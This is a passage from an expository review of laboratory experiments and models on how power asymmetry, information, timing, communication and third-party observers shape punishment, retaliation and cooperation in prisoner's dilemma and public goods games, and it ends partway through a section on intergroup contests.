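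A strong player's punishment was large enough to deter a selfish partner. It cut a lone defector's payoff from 3 units to −1, less than the 1 unit from mutual cooperation, while a weak player's punishment still left the defector with 2. Bone and colleagues therefore predicted that weak players would cooperate more after a strong partner punished them and would rarely retaliate.

| | Weak player, weak partner | Weak player, strong partner | Strong player, strong partner | Strong player, weak partner |
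|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| Punished a defecting partner after cooperating | 25% | 31% | 39% | 59% |
| Retaliated after punishment for defecting | 0% | 21% | 24% | 0% |
| Sat out the round | 12% | 19% | 8% | 4% |

Players retaliated only against strong partners, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Weak players did so about as often as strong players.

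The zeros are less surprising given how narrowly Bone and colleagues defined retaliation. They counted an act only if a player defected, was punished, and then punished the partner in a round when the partner cooperated. The whole experiment had only 107 opportunities for this. Weak players also punished less often, and each punishment removed only 1 unit, which targets may not have thought worth avenging.

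Bone and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on Fehr and Rockenbach's finding that people resist sanctions they see as selfish. A strong player who pays 1 unit to remove 4 gains 3 units relative to the partner, who may see the punishment as an attempt to get ahead. A weak player who pays 1 unit to remove 1 gains no relative advantage, so the partner is less likely to see the punishment as selfish.

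Punishment also did not improve the behavior of those who received it. The figures below cover players who had defected against a cooperating partner.

| Cooperated in the next round | Partner did not punish | Partner punished |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players | 43% | 35% |
| Strong players with a weak partner | 59% | 61% |
| Strong players with a strong partner | 71% | 22% |

Only the last of these differences was clear. It may exaggerate the harm, because players chose whom to punish and may have reserved punishment for partners who already seemed determined to defect. Whether the partner had cooperated or defected mattered much more. Defectors switched to cooperation 48 percent of the time if the partner had just cooperated and 10 percent if the partner had also defected. Some players avoided further punishment by sitting out the next round instead of cooperating.

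Yet both types of player cooperated more when their partner was strong. The threat of heavy punishment may have kept people cooperating, even though carrying it out did not get defectors to cooperate. This would be consistent with Dreber and colleagues' finding that players in Boston cooperated much more when punishment was possible, although they seldom used it.

If threats were responsible for the cooperation, the total power in a pair seems to have mattered more than how it was divided. Cooperation averaged 70 percent in pairs of weak players, 84 percent in pairs of strong players, and about 77.5 percent in mixed pairs, almost exactly halfway between. All pairs played with punishment, so the experiment does not show how much they would have cooperated without the threat of it.

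### When cooperation comes in degrees

Players in that experiment could only cooperate fully or not at all. Someone who had already decided to cooperate could not do more in response to punishment, which may have hidden its effect. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) let 120 new participants choose how much to cooperate.

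Both players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds, and the shorter choice ended the round. Each player earned 1 unit for every second they both cooperated. Whoever chose the shorter time also received a bonus of 6 units, which the players split if they chose the same time. Two players who both chose five seconds earned 8 units each, but a player who chose four seconds against a partner's five earned 10 and left the partner with 4. Strong players could now remove 6 units for every unit spent, while weak players could still remove only 1.

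Cooperation followed the same pattern as before. Weak players chose a median of 2.5 seconds with a weak partner and 3.3 with a strong one. Strong players chose a median of 3.2 seconds with a weak partner and 3.9 with a strong one. Strong players were also more likely than weak players to punish a less cooperative partner. They did so 41 percent of the time when the partner was weak and 30 percent when the partner was strong.

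Punishment again had no detectable effect on whether the target cooperated more in the next round. This time players retaliated in every kind of pair, and neither their own strength nor their partner's clearly changed how often they did so. The results therefore did not replicate the odd earlier finding that players retaliate only against strong partners, or support the prediction that strength protects a punisher from retaliation.

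The fines may have been too weak a test. A player who undercut a strong partner by one second and was punished still finished the round with 4 units, while the punisher had 3, so anyone who mainly wanted to beat the partner had no reason to stop. The target also learned only that the partner had been willing to cooperate for longer, not how much longer, so it was hard to know what would satisfy the partner.

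Bone and colleagues add that a female cleaner fish who fights back could be killed, whereas their players risked a small, known sum. Players also could not escalate a punishment, and the instructions called them "type 1" and "type 2," which may not have made anyone feel dominant or subordinate. The experiments are good evidence that a cheaper fine is not enough to prevent retaliation in a pair, but much weaker evidence about an employer who can dismiss a worker or a bully who can injure a victim.

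### A model in which power means having more to give

Unequal power may also affect cooperation when nobody can pay to punish. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, using mathematical models and computer simulations rather than human players.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs each player *c*. A powerful player who cooperates gives the partner (1 + α)*b*, and a weak player gives (1 − α)*b*, where α measures how unequal they are. The total benefit of mutual cooperation is the same at every level of inequality. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability *w*. Each player either plays tit-for-tat or always defects.

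The powerful player is the one with the least reason to cooperate, because the weak partner has little to offer in return. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a powerful player who defects receives (1 − α)*b* once for free and nothing afterwards. A powerful player who cooperates receives it every round at a cost of *c*. Comparing the two shows that cooperation pays for the powerful player only if

*w* > *c* / [(1 − α)*b*].

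Suppose that cooperating costs 1 unit and that *b* is 3. Equal partners can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is above 33 percent. If α is 0.5, the powerful player needs a chance above 67 percent. The weak player needs only 22 percent, but the lower threshold does not help because tit-for-tat fails if either player prefers to defect.

Colnaghi and colleagues found that cooperation declined as inequality grew in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, where either player can do a shared job alone but each prefers that the other do it. Players who adjusted their behavior to the balance of power gained an advantage only in the snowdrift game.

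The model is compatible with the experiments by Bone and colleagues because it concerns a different kind of power. In the experiments, strong and weak players gained equally from mutual cooperation and differed only in how much they could take away from their partner. In the model, players can respond to a defector only by ceasing to cooperate, which does little damage when the player is weak. The model also leaves out anger, fairness and every strategy more forgiving than tit-for-tat. However, it includes a risk that the experiments did not, which is that a powerful partner may defect simply because the relationship is worth less to them.

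### Why pairs are a poor guide to groups

In a pair, a player can already sanction the partner, and no one else, by refusing to cooperate. In the less generous game of Dreber and colleagues, switching from cooperation to defection lowers the partner's payoff by 3 units and raises the player's own by 2. A player who could pay to fine the partner can therefore defect instead and gain from it.

In a group, a player cannot withhold cooperation from the free rider alone. In the standard public goods game, a contributor who withholds 20 tokens to get back at a free rider costs the free rider 8 tokens, but also costs each of the two other contributors 8. A fine can target the free rider alone. *When Punishment Pays* and Bone and colleagues both argue for this reason that punishment may be more useful in groups, even if it adds little in pairs.

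In a pair, the punisher keeps any improvement that follows punishment. In Nikiforakis's groups, everyone shared the improvement, but only the punisher risked revenge. Experiments with pairs therefore cannot show whether people hold back from punishing in the hope that someone else will take the risk. They also cannot show whether several members who punish together are safer, or seem more legitimate, than one strong member who acts alone.

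The rule that worked best in pairs has also been tried in groups. Xiao and Kunreuther cite a public goods experiment by Marco Faillo, Daniela Grieco and Luca Zarri in which members could punish only those who had contributed less than they had. Cooperation was twice as high as when anyone could punish anyone.

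## Whether retaliation or the surrounding rules cause the decline

In Nikiforakis's groups, a free rider could take revenge on a cooperator without anyone else finding out. The other cooperators could neither defend the punisher nor penalize the revenge.

Cooperation may therefore have declined for either of two reasons. The retaliation explanation is that people strike back whenever they can, and fear of this stops cooperators from punishing. The rules explanation is that the power to strike back does harm only in groups whose members cannot see revenge or respond to it.

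The rules explanation draws on a theory about why people punish. Leaving punishment to others is a kind of free riding. *In Broad Daylight* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015) traces one proposed solution to Axelrod, who described a "meta-norm" of punishing people who let defectors off. It also cites Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, who suggested that this kind of higher-order punishment may explain how the inclination to punish evolved. Nikiforakis's rules did not allow participants to punish others for failing to punish.

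### Separating revenge from other punishment

*Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) varied what players knew about one another's punishments. The 120 students, recruited at the University of Rennes, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four and got new labels every round. Payoffs and punishment prices were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

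In every treatment, players could punish anyone in their group. The treatments differed in the number of punishment stages and in what players learned between stages.

| Treatment | Punishment stages | What players learned before punishing again | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | – | 15.5 | about 23 |
| Revenge Only | 2 | Who had punished them | 7.2 | 19.9 |
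| No Revenge | 2 | Who had punished each of the others | 16.2 | about 26 |
| Full Information | 2 | Who had punished whom | 10.6 | about 23 |
| Six-Stage Full Information | 5 | Who had punished whom in every earlier stage | 9.9 | about 11 |

Only the 19.9 is a reported average. The other earnings are rough estimates from average contributions and punishment. The same method gives 20.5 for Revenge Only, so it seems reasonably accurate there, but the six-stage estimate is less certain because punishment was heavy. Denant-Boemont and colleagues report that average earnings in the six-stage treatment were negative in the early rounds and never reached 20, the amount players would earn if nobody contributed or punished.

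The best test of revenge is the comparison between No Revenge and Full Information. Both had the same stages and permitted targets, and they differed only in whether players knew who had punished them. Contributions were 5.6 tokens lower when players knew, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Seeing how others punished had a smaller effect. With this information, contributions were 0.7 tokens higher when players could not identify their own punishers (No Revenge compared with Baseline) and 3.4 tokens higher when they could (Full Information compared with Revenge Only). Neither difference was statistically significant. With six groups per treatment, a gain of about 3 tokens could well be real, but it would not make up for the harm done by revenge. Under Full Information, where everyone could see and punish revenge, contributions were still about 5 tokens below the Baseline, though this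 difference was only borderline significant.

Players in Rennes followed a meta-norm of punishing people who failed to punish, but it was too weak to offset the effect of revenge. Under both Full Information and No Revenge, those who had punished less than average received more punishment points in the next stage, and they then punished more in the following round. In Revenge Only, by contrast, players who had punished a lot assigned about half a point less in the next round for every point they received in reply.

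The three extra stages in the six-stage treatment led to more punishment. Players assigned 4.1 punishment points each per round, 2.7 times as many as in any other treatment. Some seem to have waited to punish until the last stage, when nobody could respond.

One quarrel began after player A contributed 12 tokens and player D contributed none. A assigned D 5 points, D replied with 1, A added 3, D replied with 2, and A finished with 2 more. The 10 points D received wiped out all 32.8 tokens D had kept or earned from the project. A lost 30 percent of 20.8 tokens and paid 15 tokens to punish D, so A ended the round with a slight loss.

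### Judging people by their record of punishing

Players can also learn how others punish without learning who punished whom. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006), in *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?*, tested this with groups of four students at Brown University. Players could punish one another every round, paying 1 token for every 4 they removed. After every third round, they could punish again based on each person's recent record.

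The record showed how much a player had punished below-average, average and above-average contributors, but not whom they had punished. A free rider could not tell who had punished them, but could still retaliate against anyone who tended to punish free riders. The records came from the player's own group in one version and from everyone in the session in the other.

| | One punishment stage, 10 rounds | One punishment stage, 20 rounds | Records from own group | Records from whole session |
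|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Cost of ordinary punishment | 1.64 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Cost of punishment based on records | – | – | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Average earnings | 12.5 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

These figures come from the working paper, *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (2004), which reported a significant gain in earnings from a one-tailed test on both versions pooled. The published article describes the gains in contributions and efficiency as slight and not significant. The groups with only one punishment stage came from earlier experiments.

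The second stage discouraged punishment of cooperators. When the records came from the player's own group, each token of punishment aimed at an above-average contributor was associated with about 0.86 tokens of punishment for the punisher, compared with 0.29 when the target was a below-average contributor. Punishment of above-average contributors had disappeared by the last round.

However, people who had not punished anyone received the least punishment, the opposite of what a meta-norm would produce. Free riders who had lost money also used the records to target people who punished free riders, which probably canceled some of the benefit. An extra punishment stage did not reduce cooperation here or in the No Revenge treatment, and in both, players could not tell who had punished them.

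### When everyone can see who punished whom

Kamei and Putterman varied both what players could see and when they could respond. In their experiment, 324 Brown students played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four, with a punishment ratio of 1:3.

| Who saw each punishment | When players could respond to it | Earlier rounds shown on screen? | Player labels | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings |
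|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | No | Changed | 14.5 | 26.6 |
| Only the target | At once | No | Changed | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Only the target | At once | Yes | Changed | 13.7 | 26.6 |
| Only the target | After the next contributions | Last round only | Changed | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Nobody | – | No | Fixed | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Everyone | At once | No | Fixed | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| Everyone | At once | Yes | Fixed | 18.3 | 29.5 |
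| Everyone | After the next contributions | Yes | Fixed | 16.7 | 28.3 |

When only the target saw the punishment and could respond at once, the target could punish only the person who had punished them. In the other designs that allowed a response, players could punish anyone.

Only the design that closely followed Nikiforakis's rules did worse than its reference group. Contributions fell from 14.5 to 10.3 tokens, a difference of borderline significance. The harm disappeared when players had to wait until after the next contributions to respond, even though targets still knew who had punished them and nobody else did. The power to retaliate therefore does not by itself make cooperation decline. Kamei and Putterman suggest that waiting lets tempers cool and gives a free rider the chance to contribute more before anyone punishes again.

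Groups contributed most when everyone could see all punishments, respond at once and consult the record of earlier rounds. They contributed and earned significantly more than the reference group with fixed labels. This design differed from the worst one in several ways, including the fixed labels and the freedom to punish anyone, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered most.

The gain did not come from bystanders punishing people who misused punishment. In an earlier draft, Kamei and Putterman counted the cases in which an above-average contributor could have punished someone for attacking another cooperator. They found 16 in the two designs where everyone saw the punishments and could respond at once, and the contributor punished in only one of them. In the last stage, players sometimes punished people who had not punished anyone, but most of those people had contributed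 little, so this was probably late punishment for free riding.

The groups did differ in who took revenge. In the most successful groups, players who had contributed less than their punisher struck back only 5.6 percent of the time. Antisocial punishment, counted here as punishment of anyone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, was more than seven times as likely to provoke retaliation. In the least successful groups, it was less than twice as likely to do so as punishment of low contributors. These comparisons rest on few cases, and the researchers could not confirm them with statistical tests.

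### Why full information could deter revenge

In the draft, Kamei and Putterman assume that most people will contribute if others do, a few will free ride regardless, and some are undecided. A free rider who sees only the punishment aimed at him can easily take it as a personal attack. Players who see all the punishment notice that most of it goes to people who contribute little. That may persuade undecided players to contribute, and perhaps to punish free riders too. Free riders may also come to feel that they deserved their punishment. In Hopfensitz and Reuben's experiment, angry players who also felt guilty did not retaliate.

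Full information also makes revenge riskier. Suppose that a free rider spends 2 tokens to remove 6 from a punisher. If nobody else finds out, the revenge costs 2 tokens. If the two other contributors see it and each spend 1 token in response, the free rider loses another 6. When the chance of that response is *q*, the average cost of revenge is

2 + 6*q*.

If there is an even chance that bystanders will punish revenge, its expected cost rises from 2 tokens to 5. A free rider who expects this may accept the original punishment without retaliating, which leaves bystanders nothing to punish. Bystanders almost never punished, which could be because the threat deterred revenge or because free riders accepted the group's standard. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

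The threat works only if the group can recognize the retaliator later, which may explain why full information did not protect cooperation in Rennes. Players there got new labels every round, so anyone who took revenge in the last stage became anonymous again. Kamei and Putterman consider this the most important difference between the two experiments, although the cities and the punishment prices also differed.

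Their own results fit this account. When labels were fixed but the screens did not show earlier rounds, players never learned who had punished them in the last stage. That stage accounted for about 70 percent of the money lost to punishment, and contributions were not clearly higher than in the reference group. The improvement came only when the next round's screen also showed last-stage punishments.

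Established communities may have an advantage over laboratory groups because they have norms that regulate punishment. Mathew (2017) describes such norms in a natural system of peer sanctioning. In experiments, by contrast, strangers have to work out within an hour or so whose punishment was fair, and they often punish the enforcers instead of those who leave enforcement to others.

### The same rules in Tianjin

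Fu, Ji and colleagues repeated the two most different designs with university students in Tianjin, China (*Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable*, 2017). In the main treatments, 240 participants played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four.

Twenty groups played without punishment and twenty with ordinary punishment. In ten more groups, players learned who had punished them and could punish those people in return, much as in Nikiforakis's experiment. In the last ten groups, players saw all punishments, could respond to anyone, kept the same labels and could consult the record.

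Contributions were significantly higher in all three punishment treatments than without punishment. Adding a chance to respond made no significant difference to contributions or earnings, whether players saw all punishments or only those aimed at themselves. Each of these designs had ten groups, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed, but there was no sign of the steep drop seen in Rennes.

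The students in Tianjin retaliated against 29 percent of punishments under the rules closest to Nikiforakis's, about as often as his players had. But only 5 percent of the original punishment fell on people who had contributed at least the group average. Players were more than twice as likely to retaliate when the punisher had contributed no more than they had.

| Punishments that drew a response | Players saw only punishment aimed at themselves | Players saw all punishment |
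|---|---|---|
| Punisher had contributed more than the target | 28% | 24% |
| Punisher had contributed the same or less | 62% | 56% |

The pattern was much the same with and without full information, so players did not need to see the whole group's behavior to distinguish fair from unfair punishment. This weakens the claim that players need full information to direct revenge at the right people. The result also counts against the idea that groups need a meta-norm, because non-punishers received the least punishment, as in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment.

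Fu and colleagues checked whether Tianjin students behave differently from people elsewhere by comparing them with participants in an earlier international study. The students were similar to Europeans and Americans in most respects, which makes a cultural explanation less likely but leaves the conflict with the Rennes results unexplained.

### Letting players explain themselves

Someone who is fined can tell that another person is displeased, but not what the punisher wants. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016) suspected that people take revenge partly because they do not see the punishment as legitimate. They tested this at the University of Valencia with 192 students in 48 fixed groups.

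Every group played 30 rounds. Players could punish and then punish again only in rounds 11 to 20, at a ratio of 1:3. Labels stayed fixed. Players could target anyone but saw only the punishment aimed at themselves.

Some groups could not communicate. In others, players could send a message in the first punishment stage saying how much people should contribute and giving one of three ready-made reasons. In a third set of groups, anyone who punished in the second stage had to write a message to the person they punished. The remaining groups had both kinds of message.

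| Rounds 11 to 20 | Average contribution, out of 20 | Change from rounds 1 to 10 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 10.0 | +1.6 | 22.6 |
| Message about contributions | 15.0 | +3.9 | 26.6 |
| Required message with second-stage punishment | 15.4 | +7.2 | 25.7 |
| Both kinds of message | 14.1 | +4.9 | 25.7 |

All three kinds of communication raised contributions significantly, and earnings were higher too by rounds 16 to 20. Measuring changes from the first ten rounds is useful because groups that could later send messages about contributions happened to be more cooperative from the start. Allowing both kinds of message was no better than allowing one.

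About 70 percent of the ready-made messages gave the reason that everyone would be better off, and fewer than 10 percent warned of consequences. Players also used the required messages to ask for higher contributions, so the messages did more than make people justify revenge. First-stage punishment was about equally common with and without messages. There was some sign that messages reduced second-stage punishment, but the clearest difference was in contributions.

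To judge whether the second punishment stage did any harm, Andrighetto and colleagues compared these groups with groups from experiments they had published in 2013. The participants came from the same pool and the instructions were nearly identical, but comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment.

| | One punishment stage (2013 experiments) | Two punishment stages |
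|---|---|---|
| Contributions, no messages | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| Contributions, message about contributions | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| Earnings, no messages | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| Earnings, message about contributions | 28.0 | 26.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that counter-punishment lowers earnings when people cannot communicate, but in their own figures, groups without messages earned slightly more when counter-punishment was possible than when it was not. A single punishment stage had also done little for cooperation in Valencia, so retaliation had little improvement to undo. The experiment is good evidence that communication helps groups in which people can retaliate, but weak evidence about whether retaliation hurts groups that cannot communicate.

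### Which explanation fits which design

The table below compares contributions in each design with those of groups that could punish but could not knowingly retaliate.

| Design | Permitted targets of the response | What players saw | Contributions | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikiforakis | Own punishers | Own punishers | Lower | Either |
| Rennes, Revenge Only | Anyone | Own punishers | Lower | Either |
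| Rennes, No Revenge | Anyone | Punishment of others | No clear difference | Retaliation |
| Rennes, Full Information, two or five punishment stages | Anyone | All punishment in the round | Lower, borderline with two stages | Retaliation |
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | Anyone with a record on screen | Records without targets' names | No clear difference | Retaliation |
| Kamei and Putterman, target sees, immediate response | Own punishers | Own punishers | Lower, borderline | Either |
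| Same, with earlier rounds shown | Own punishers | Own punishers, past and present | No clear difference | Rules |
| Kamei and Putterman, target sees, delayed response | Anyone | Own punishers in the last round | No clear difference | Rules |
| Kamei and Putterman, everyone sees, no record | Anyone | All first-stage punishment | No clear difference | Rules |
| Kamei and Putterman, everyone sees, delayed response | Anyone | All punishment, past rounds | No clear difference | Rules |
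| Kamei and Putterman, everyone sees, immediate response with record | Anyone | All punishment, past and present | Higher | Rules |
| Fu and colleagues, target sees | Own punishers | Own punishers | No clear difference | Neither |
| Fu and colleagues, everyone sees | Anyone | All punishment, past and present | No clear difference | Rules, weakly |
| Andrighetto and colleagues, with or without messages | Anyone | Own punishers | No clear difference from the 2013 groups | Rules, weakly |

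Letting players punish a wider range of targets does not seem to protect cooperation by itself, and information, memory and timing appear to matter more. Players in Revenge Only could punish anyone, yet they contributed less than half as much as those in the Baseline. In one of Kamei and Putterman's designs, which included a record of earlier rounds, players could respond only to their own punishers, and they contributed about as much as the reference group.

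Cooperation declined only where players could find out who had punished them, as the retaliation explanation holds. But it often did not decline even when they could find out, so the surrounding rules matter too. The evidence that bystanders limit revenge by punishing it is much weaker. Bystanders almost never did so at Brown, and in Rennes their freedom to do so was not enough.

The threat of feuds hurt cooperation in Nikiforakis and Engelmann's experiment despite fixed labels. Timing may also explain this, since their rounds paused for as long as people kept punishing one another. Kamei and Putterman allowed at most two punishment stages before everyone had to contribute again. They compare this to a work team that has to keep working while its members quarrel.

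## Whether sanctions work better from inside or outside the group

In the groups described so far, anyone who punished a free rider had also lost money because of the free riding. Someone who has lost nothing may seem more impartial and provoke less retaliation, but also has less reason to pay for punishment.

Experiments have studied punishers in four positions: the injured party, who lost money through the offense; a fellow group member, who shares a loss with the rest of the group; an observer, who neither gains nor loses by the offense; and a member of a rival group, who may even gain when people on the other side fail to cooperate. The single designated punisher in O'Gorman and colleagues' groups is a fellow group member. Economists call the injured party the "second party" and the observer the "third party." In many real dilemmas only one of these two can act, as Goeschl and Jarke point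 out, so it matters how differently they behave.

### Injured parties and observers

*Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) compared sanctions from inside and outside the group with 94 students in Zurich. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player could keep 10 points or send them to the partner, and the experimenters tripled any points sent. Keeping the points always earned a player 10 more than sending them. Everyone then received another 20 points and could spend them on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the punished player.

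In one condition, players could punish their own partner. In the other, they could punish only someone from a different pair, whose choice had not affected them. No two players could punish each other's partners, which ruled out an exchange of favors.

| Who could punish the defector | Share who punished | Average points spent | Average loss to the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defector's own partner | 67% | 8.4 | 25.2 |
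| An observer, if the defector's partner had cooperated | 59% | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| An observer, if the defector's partner had also defected | 33% | 1.4 | 4.3 |

Observers were nearly as likely as partners to punish someone who had exploited a cooperator, but they spent much less on punishment. The difference is clearest among people who had cooperated themselves. Of these, 69 percent punished a partner who defected and 68 percent punished an outsider who had exploited a cooperator, but they spent an average of 9.2 points punishing the partner and 3.7 punishing the outsider.

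Defecting gained a player 10 points. A partner's punishment removed clearly more than that, which made defecting unprofitable, but a single observer's punishment removed slightly less. Fehr and Fischbacher found the same pattern when one player divided 100 points with another. For every 10 points by which the offer fell short of half, recipients removed about 13.6 points from the divider and observers removed about 6.2, so only the recipients' punishment made selfish offers unprofitable.

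A dislike of unequal earnings can explain part of this gap. Each point a selfish divider keeps puts the divider 2 points further ahead of the recipient, but only 1 point further ahead of an observer. This dislike cannot explain why about a fifth of observers in a related experiment punished pairs who had both defected, since the observers had 40 points and the defectors had only 25 each.

Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that enforcing cooperation in their game would take more than one observer, and they thought that having several observers was probably common in real life. Two observers who each punished as heavily as the one in the table would together take more than 18 points from the defector. But each might leave the punishing to the other.

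### Whether observers are safe from revenge

In Zurich, players could not retaliate against an observer. Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014), in *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions*, used a three-person game in which one player could take money from another and an observer could pay to punish the taker. In one version, the taker could then retaliate against the observer.

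Mihok (2015) reports in *Intentions Matter* that 35 percent of takers were willing to retaliate, and describes the retaliation as severe. Being outside the dispute did not protect observers, and the threat of retaliation made them much less willing to punish.

Yet players behaved no more selfishly when observers risked revenge, a result that Balafoutas and colleagues found puzzling. Each game took place only once, so they had no chance to discover that observers had become more cautious. People's expectations of observers may matter more than observers' actual behavior. Lergetporer, Angerer and colleagues (2014), in *Third-party punishment increases cooperation in children through (misaligned) expectations and conditional cooperation*, attributed part of the increase in cooperation they found among children to mistaken expectations.

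Observers who punish seem to be safer from retaliation than victims who do. Mihok tested this with 96 students at New York University Abu Dhabi. Both players in a pair had 30 units, and one could take 5 or 10 from the other. Either the victim or an observer from another pair could then pay a flat 5 units to cut the taker's income by any percentage, and the taker could retaliate on the same terms. Takers said in advance how they would respond to each possible level of punishment.

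They retaliated against victims in 54.5 percent of cases and against observers in 32.8 percent. Only 20 people made these decisions about victims and 28 about observers, and a simple comparison of the two groups found no statistically significant difference. A regression using all of their answers did find one. The result also agrees with what Munoz and Nikiforakis later found.

Mihok also found a reason to doubt that observers judge more accurately than victims. Five of the 28 observers were willing to punish someone who had taken nothing, which none of the victims did. Mihok suspected that two of the five, who chose the maximum punishment in every case, had misunderstood the game, but that would not explain the other three.

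### When several observers can act

In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) varied how many observers saw the offense to test whether observers leave punishment to one another. They recruited 254 students in Newcastle, United Kingdom, and 262 in Sonipat, India.

Two players each had 40 points and decided whether to send 16 of them to the other player. The experimenters tripled any points sent. Some pairs had one observer who could punish them, and others had three. In a final treatment, the three observers could also see how the others would punish and then punish one another. Each point used to punish took three points from the person punished, and everyone played once.

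A player gained 16 points by defecting. To cancel that gain, observers together had to spend at least 5.3 points more on a defector than on a cooperator. A single observer had to spend all of this alone, but three could split it and spend less than 2 points each.

Each British observer punished defectors less often and less heavily when two other observers were present. But the reduction was small, and defectors lost more in total to three observers than to one. Observers in India punished less overall, and the presence of others did not noticeably change how each of them punished.

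The countries differed more when observers could punish one another. British observers punished those who had failed to punish a defector and those who had punished a cooperator, which made observers more willing to punish defectors. As a result, a player whose partner cooperated would now earn the most by cooperating too. Indian observers mainly punished failure to act against defectors and responded less consistently when someone punished a cooperator. Defecting remained more profitable in India, even with three observers who could punish one another.

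The British result is more encouraging than the one from Rennes, where group members also punished people who failed to punish, but not enough to offset revenge. One reason may be that the British observers had no earlier losses to avenge. The rules also protected them, because defectors could not retaliate and the game ended before an observer could respond to another observer's punishment. The experiment therefore shows that observers can coordinate when they are safe, but it did not test whether they would do so under the threat of retaliation that Balafoutas and colleagues studied.

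Kamei and colleagues argue that the British observers wanted to conform to a norm about punishment. People who only dislike unequal earnings would have no reason to punish a fellow observer. They suggest that the norm is weaker in India because family ties there have historically been tighter, which may make people less inclined to police strangers. They acknowledge having no direct evidence for this. Students at one university in each country differ in many ways besides their ancestors' family ties, although the two samples were similar in gender, field of study and scores on a reasoning test.

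### When two groups can punish each other

Few experiments have directly compared sanctions within a group with sanctions between groups. Carpenter and Matthews (2012), in *Norm Enforcement*, came closest, with 200 participants at Middlebury College in Vermont. Two groups of four each played a separate public goods game once, side by side. Each player had 25 tokens, and each token contributed to a group's project paid 0.5 tokens to every member of that group. One group's contributions had no effect on the other group, so members of each group were only observers of the other's game.

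In some sessions, participants could punish only members of their own group, at a ratio of 1:2. In other sessions, one or both groups could also punish members of the other group. When the groups took turns, the second group learned how much each member of the first had spent on punishing outsiders.

| Who could punish | Average contribution, out of 25 | Punished inside their group | Punished outside their group | Implied average earnings |
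|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.1 | – | – | 36.1 |
| Own group only | 12.4 | 50% | – | 31.3 |
| Own group, and one group could punish the other | 12.7 | 33% | 10% | 33.2 |
| Own group and the other group, at the same time | 13.9 | 30% | 30% | 34.6 |
| Own group and the other group, in turn | 14.5 | 43% | 38% | 32.3 |

The 10 percent counts only people who had the power to punish outsiders. The earnings are calculated from average contributions and spending on punishment.

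Contributions rose as outsiders gained more power, but they were clearly higher than with inside punishment alone only when the groups took turns. People also spent less on punishing their own group when outsiders could help. Players earned less on average under every arrangement with punishment than under no punishment, although the loss was smaller when outsiders could punish. In a game played only once, punishment cannot recover its cost by improving later behavior.

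Outsiders also chose their targets better, punishing people who had contributed less than the average of their own group. Insiders punished these people too, but they also punished some who had contributed more than the average. Carpenter and Matthews suggest that insiders punish people for being different, while outsiders punish them for contributing too little.

Carpenter and Matthews's figures cast some doubt on how much people care about offenses that do not affect them. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, about 60 percent of observers had punished unfair dividers, but Carpenter and Matthews thought that having nothing else to do might have encouraged them to punish. When their own participants had a game to play and the other group could not punish in return, only 10 percent punished outsiders. That was 2 people out of 20, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

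The share was much higher when both groups could punish. Carpenter and Matthews take this as evidence that groups trade favors by punishing each other's free riders, but the evidence is thin. When groups took turns, the second group's spending on punishing outsiders was unrelated to the first group's in the raw data, and a positive relationship appeared only after they adjusted for other factors.

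The experiment cannot show whether punishment works better from inside or outside the group, because no group relied on outsiders alone. Adding outsiders also raised the number of people who could punish each free rider from three to seven. A fair test would hold that number constant and change only which group the punishers came from.

Punishment between groups also carries a risk that this design left out. Hugh-Jones and Leroch (2013) had people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from other groups and then let them punish other participants. Those whose partner had defected punished other people from the partner's group more than people from an uninvolved group. A sanction meant for one offender can thus fall on people who did nothing wrong, and their friends may want to retaliate.

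### When groups compete

A group that competes with another may use punishment to make its members fight harder. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) studied contests in which rivals spent money to win a prize. Groups spent far more than individuals, and both spent more than theory predicted for selfish players. Groups spent even more when their members could punish one another.

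A simple example shows why this kind of cooperation can make everyone poorer. Suppose that two groups of four compete for a prize worth 100 tokens to each member of the winning group, and that

chance of winning = own group's spending / total spending by both groups.

If all eight people spend 10 tokens, each group has an even chance of winning. If one member spends one more token, that group's chance rises by about 0.6 percentage points, which is worth about 0.6 tokens to each member and 2.5 to the group. The member therefore loses by spending the token, but the group gains. Within the group, this is almost the same problem as the standard public goods game, and punishing members who hold back can solve it in the same way.

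Here, however, the other group loses the 2.5 tokens that the first group gains. The gain and loss cancel out, so the eight people together are worse off by the one token contributed.

| Spending per member | Expected earnings, group A member | Expected earnings, group B member | All eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups spend 10 | 40 | 40 | 320 |
| A spends 20, B spends 10 | 46.7 | 23.3 | 280 |
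| Both groups spend 20 | 30 | 30 | 240 |

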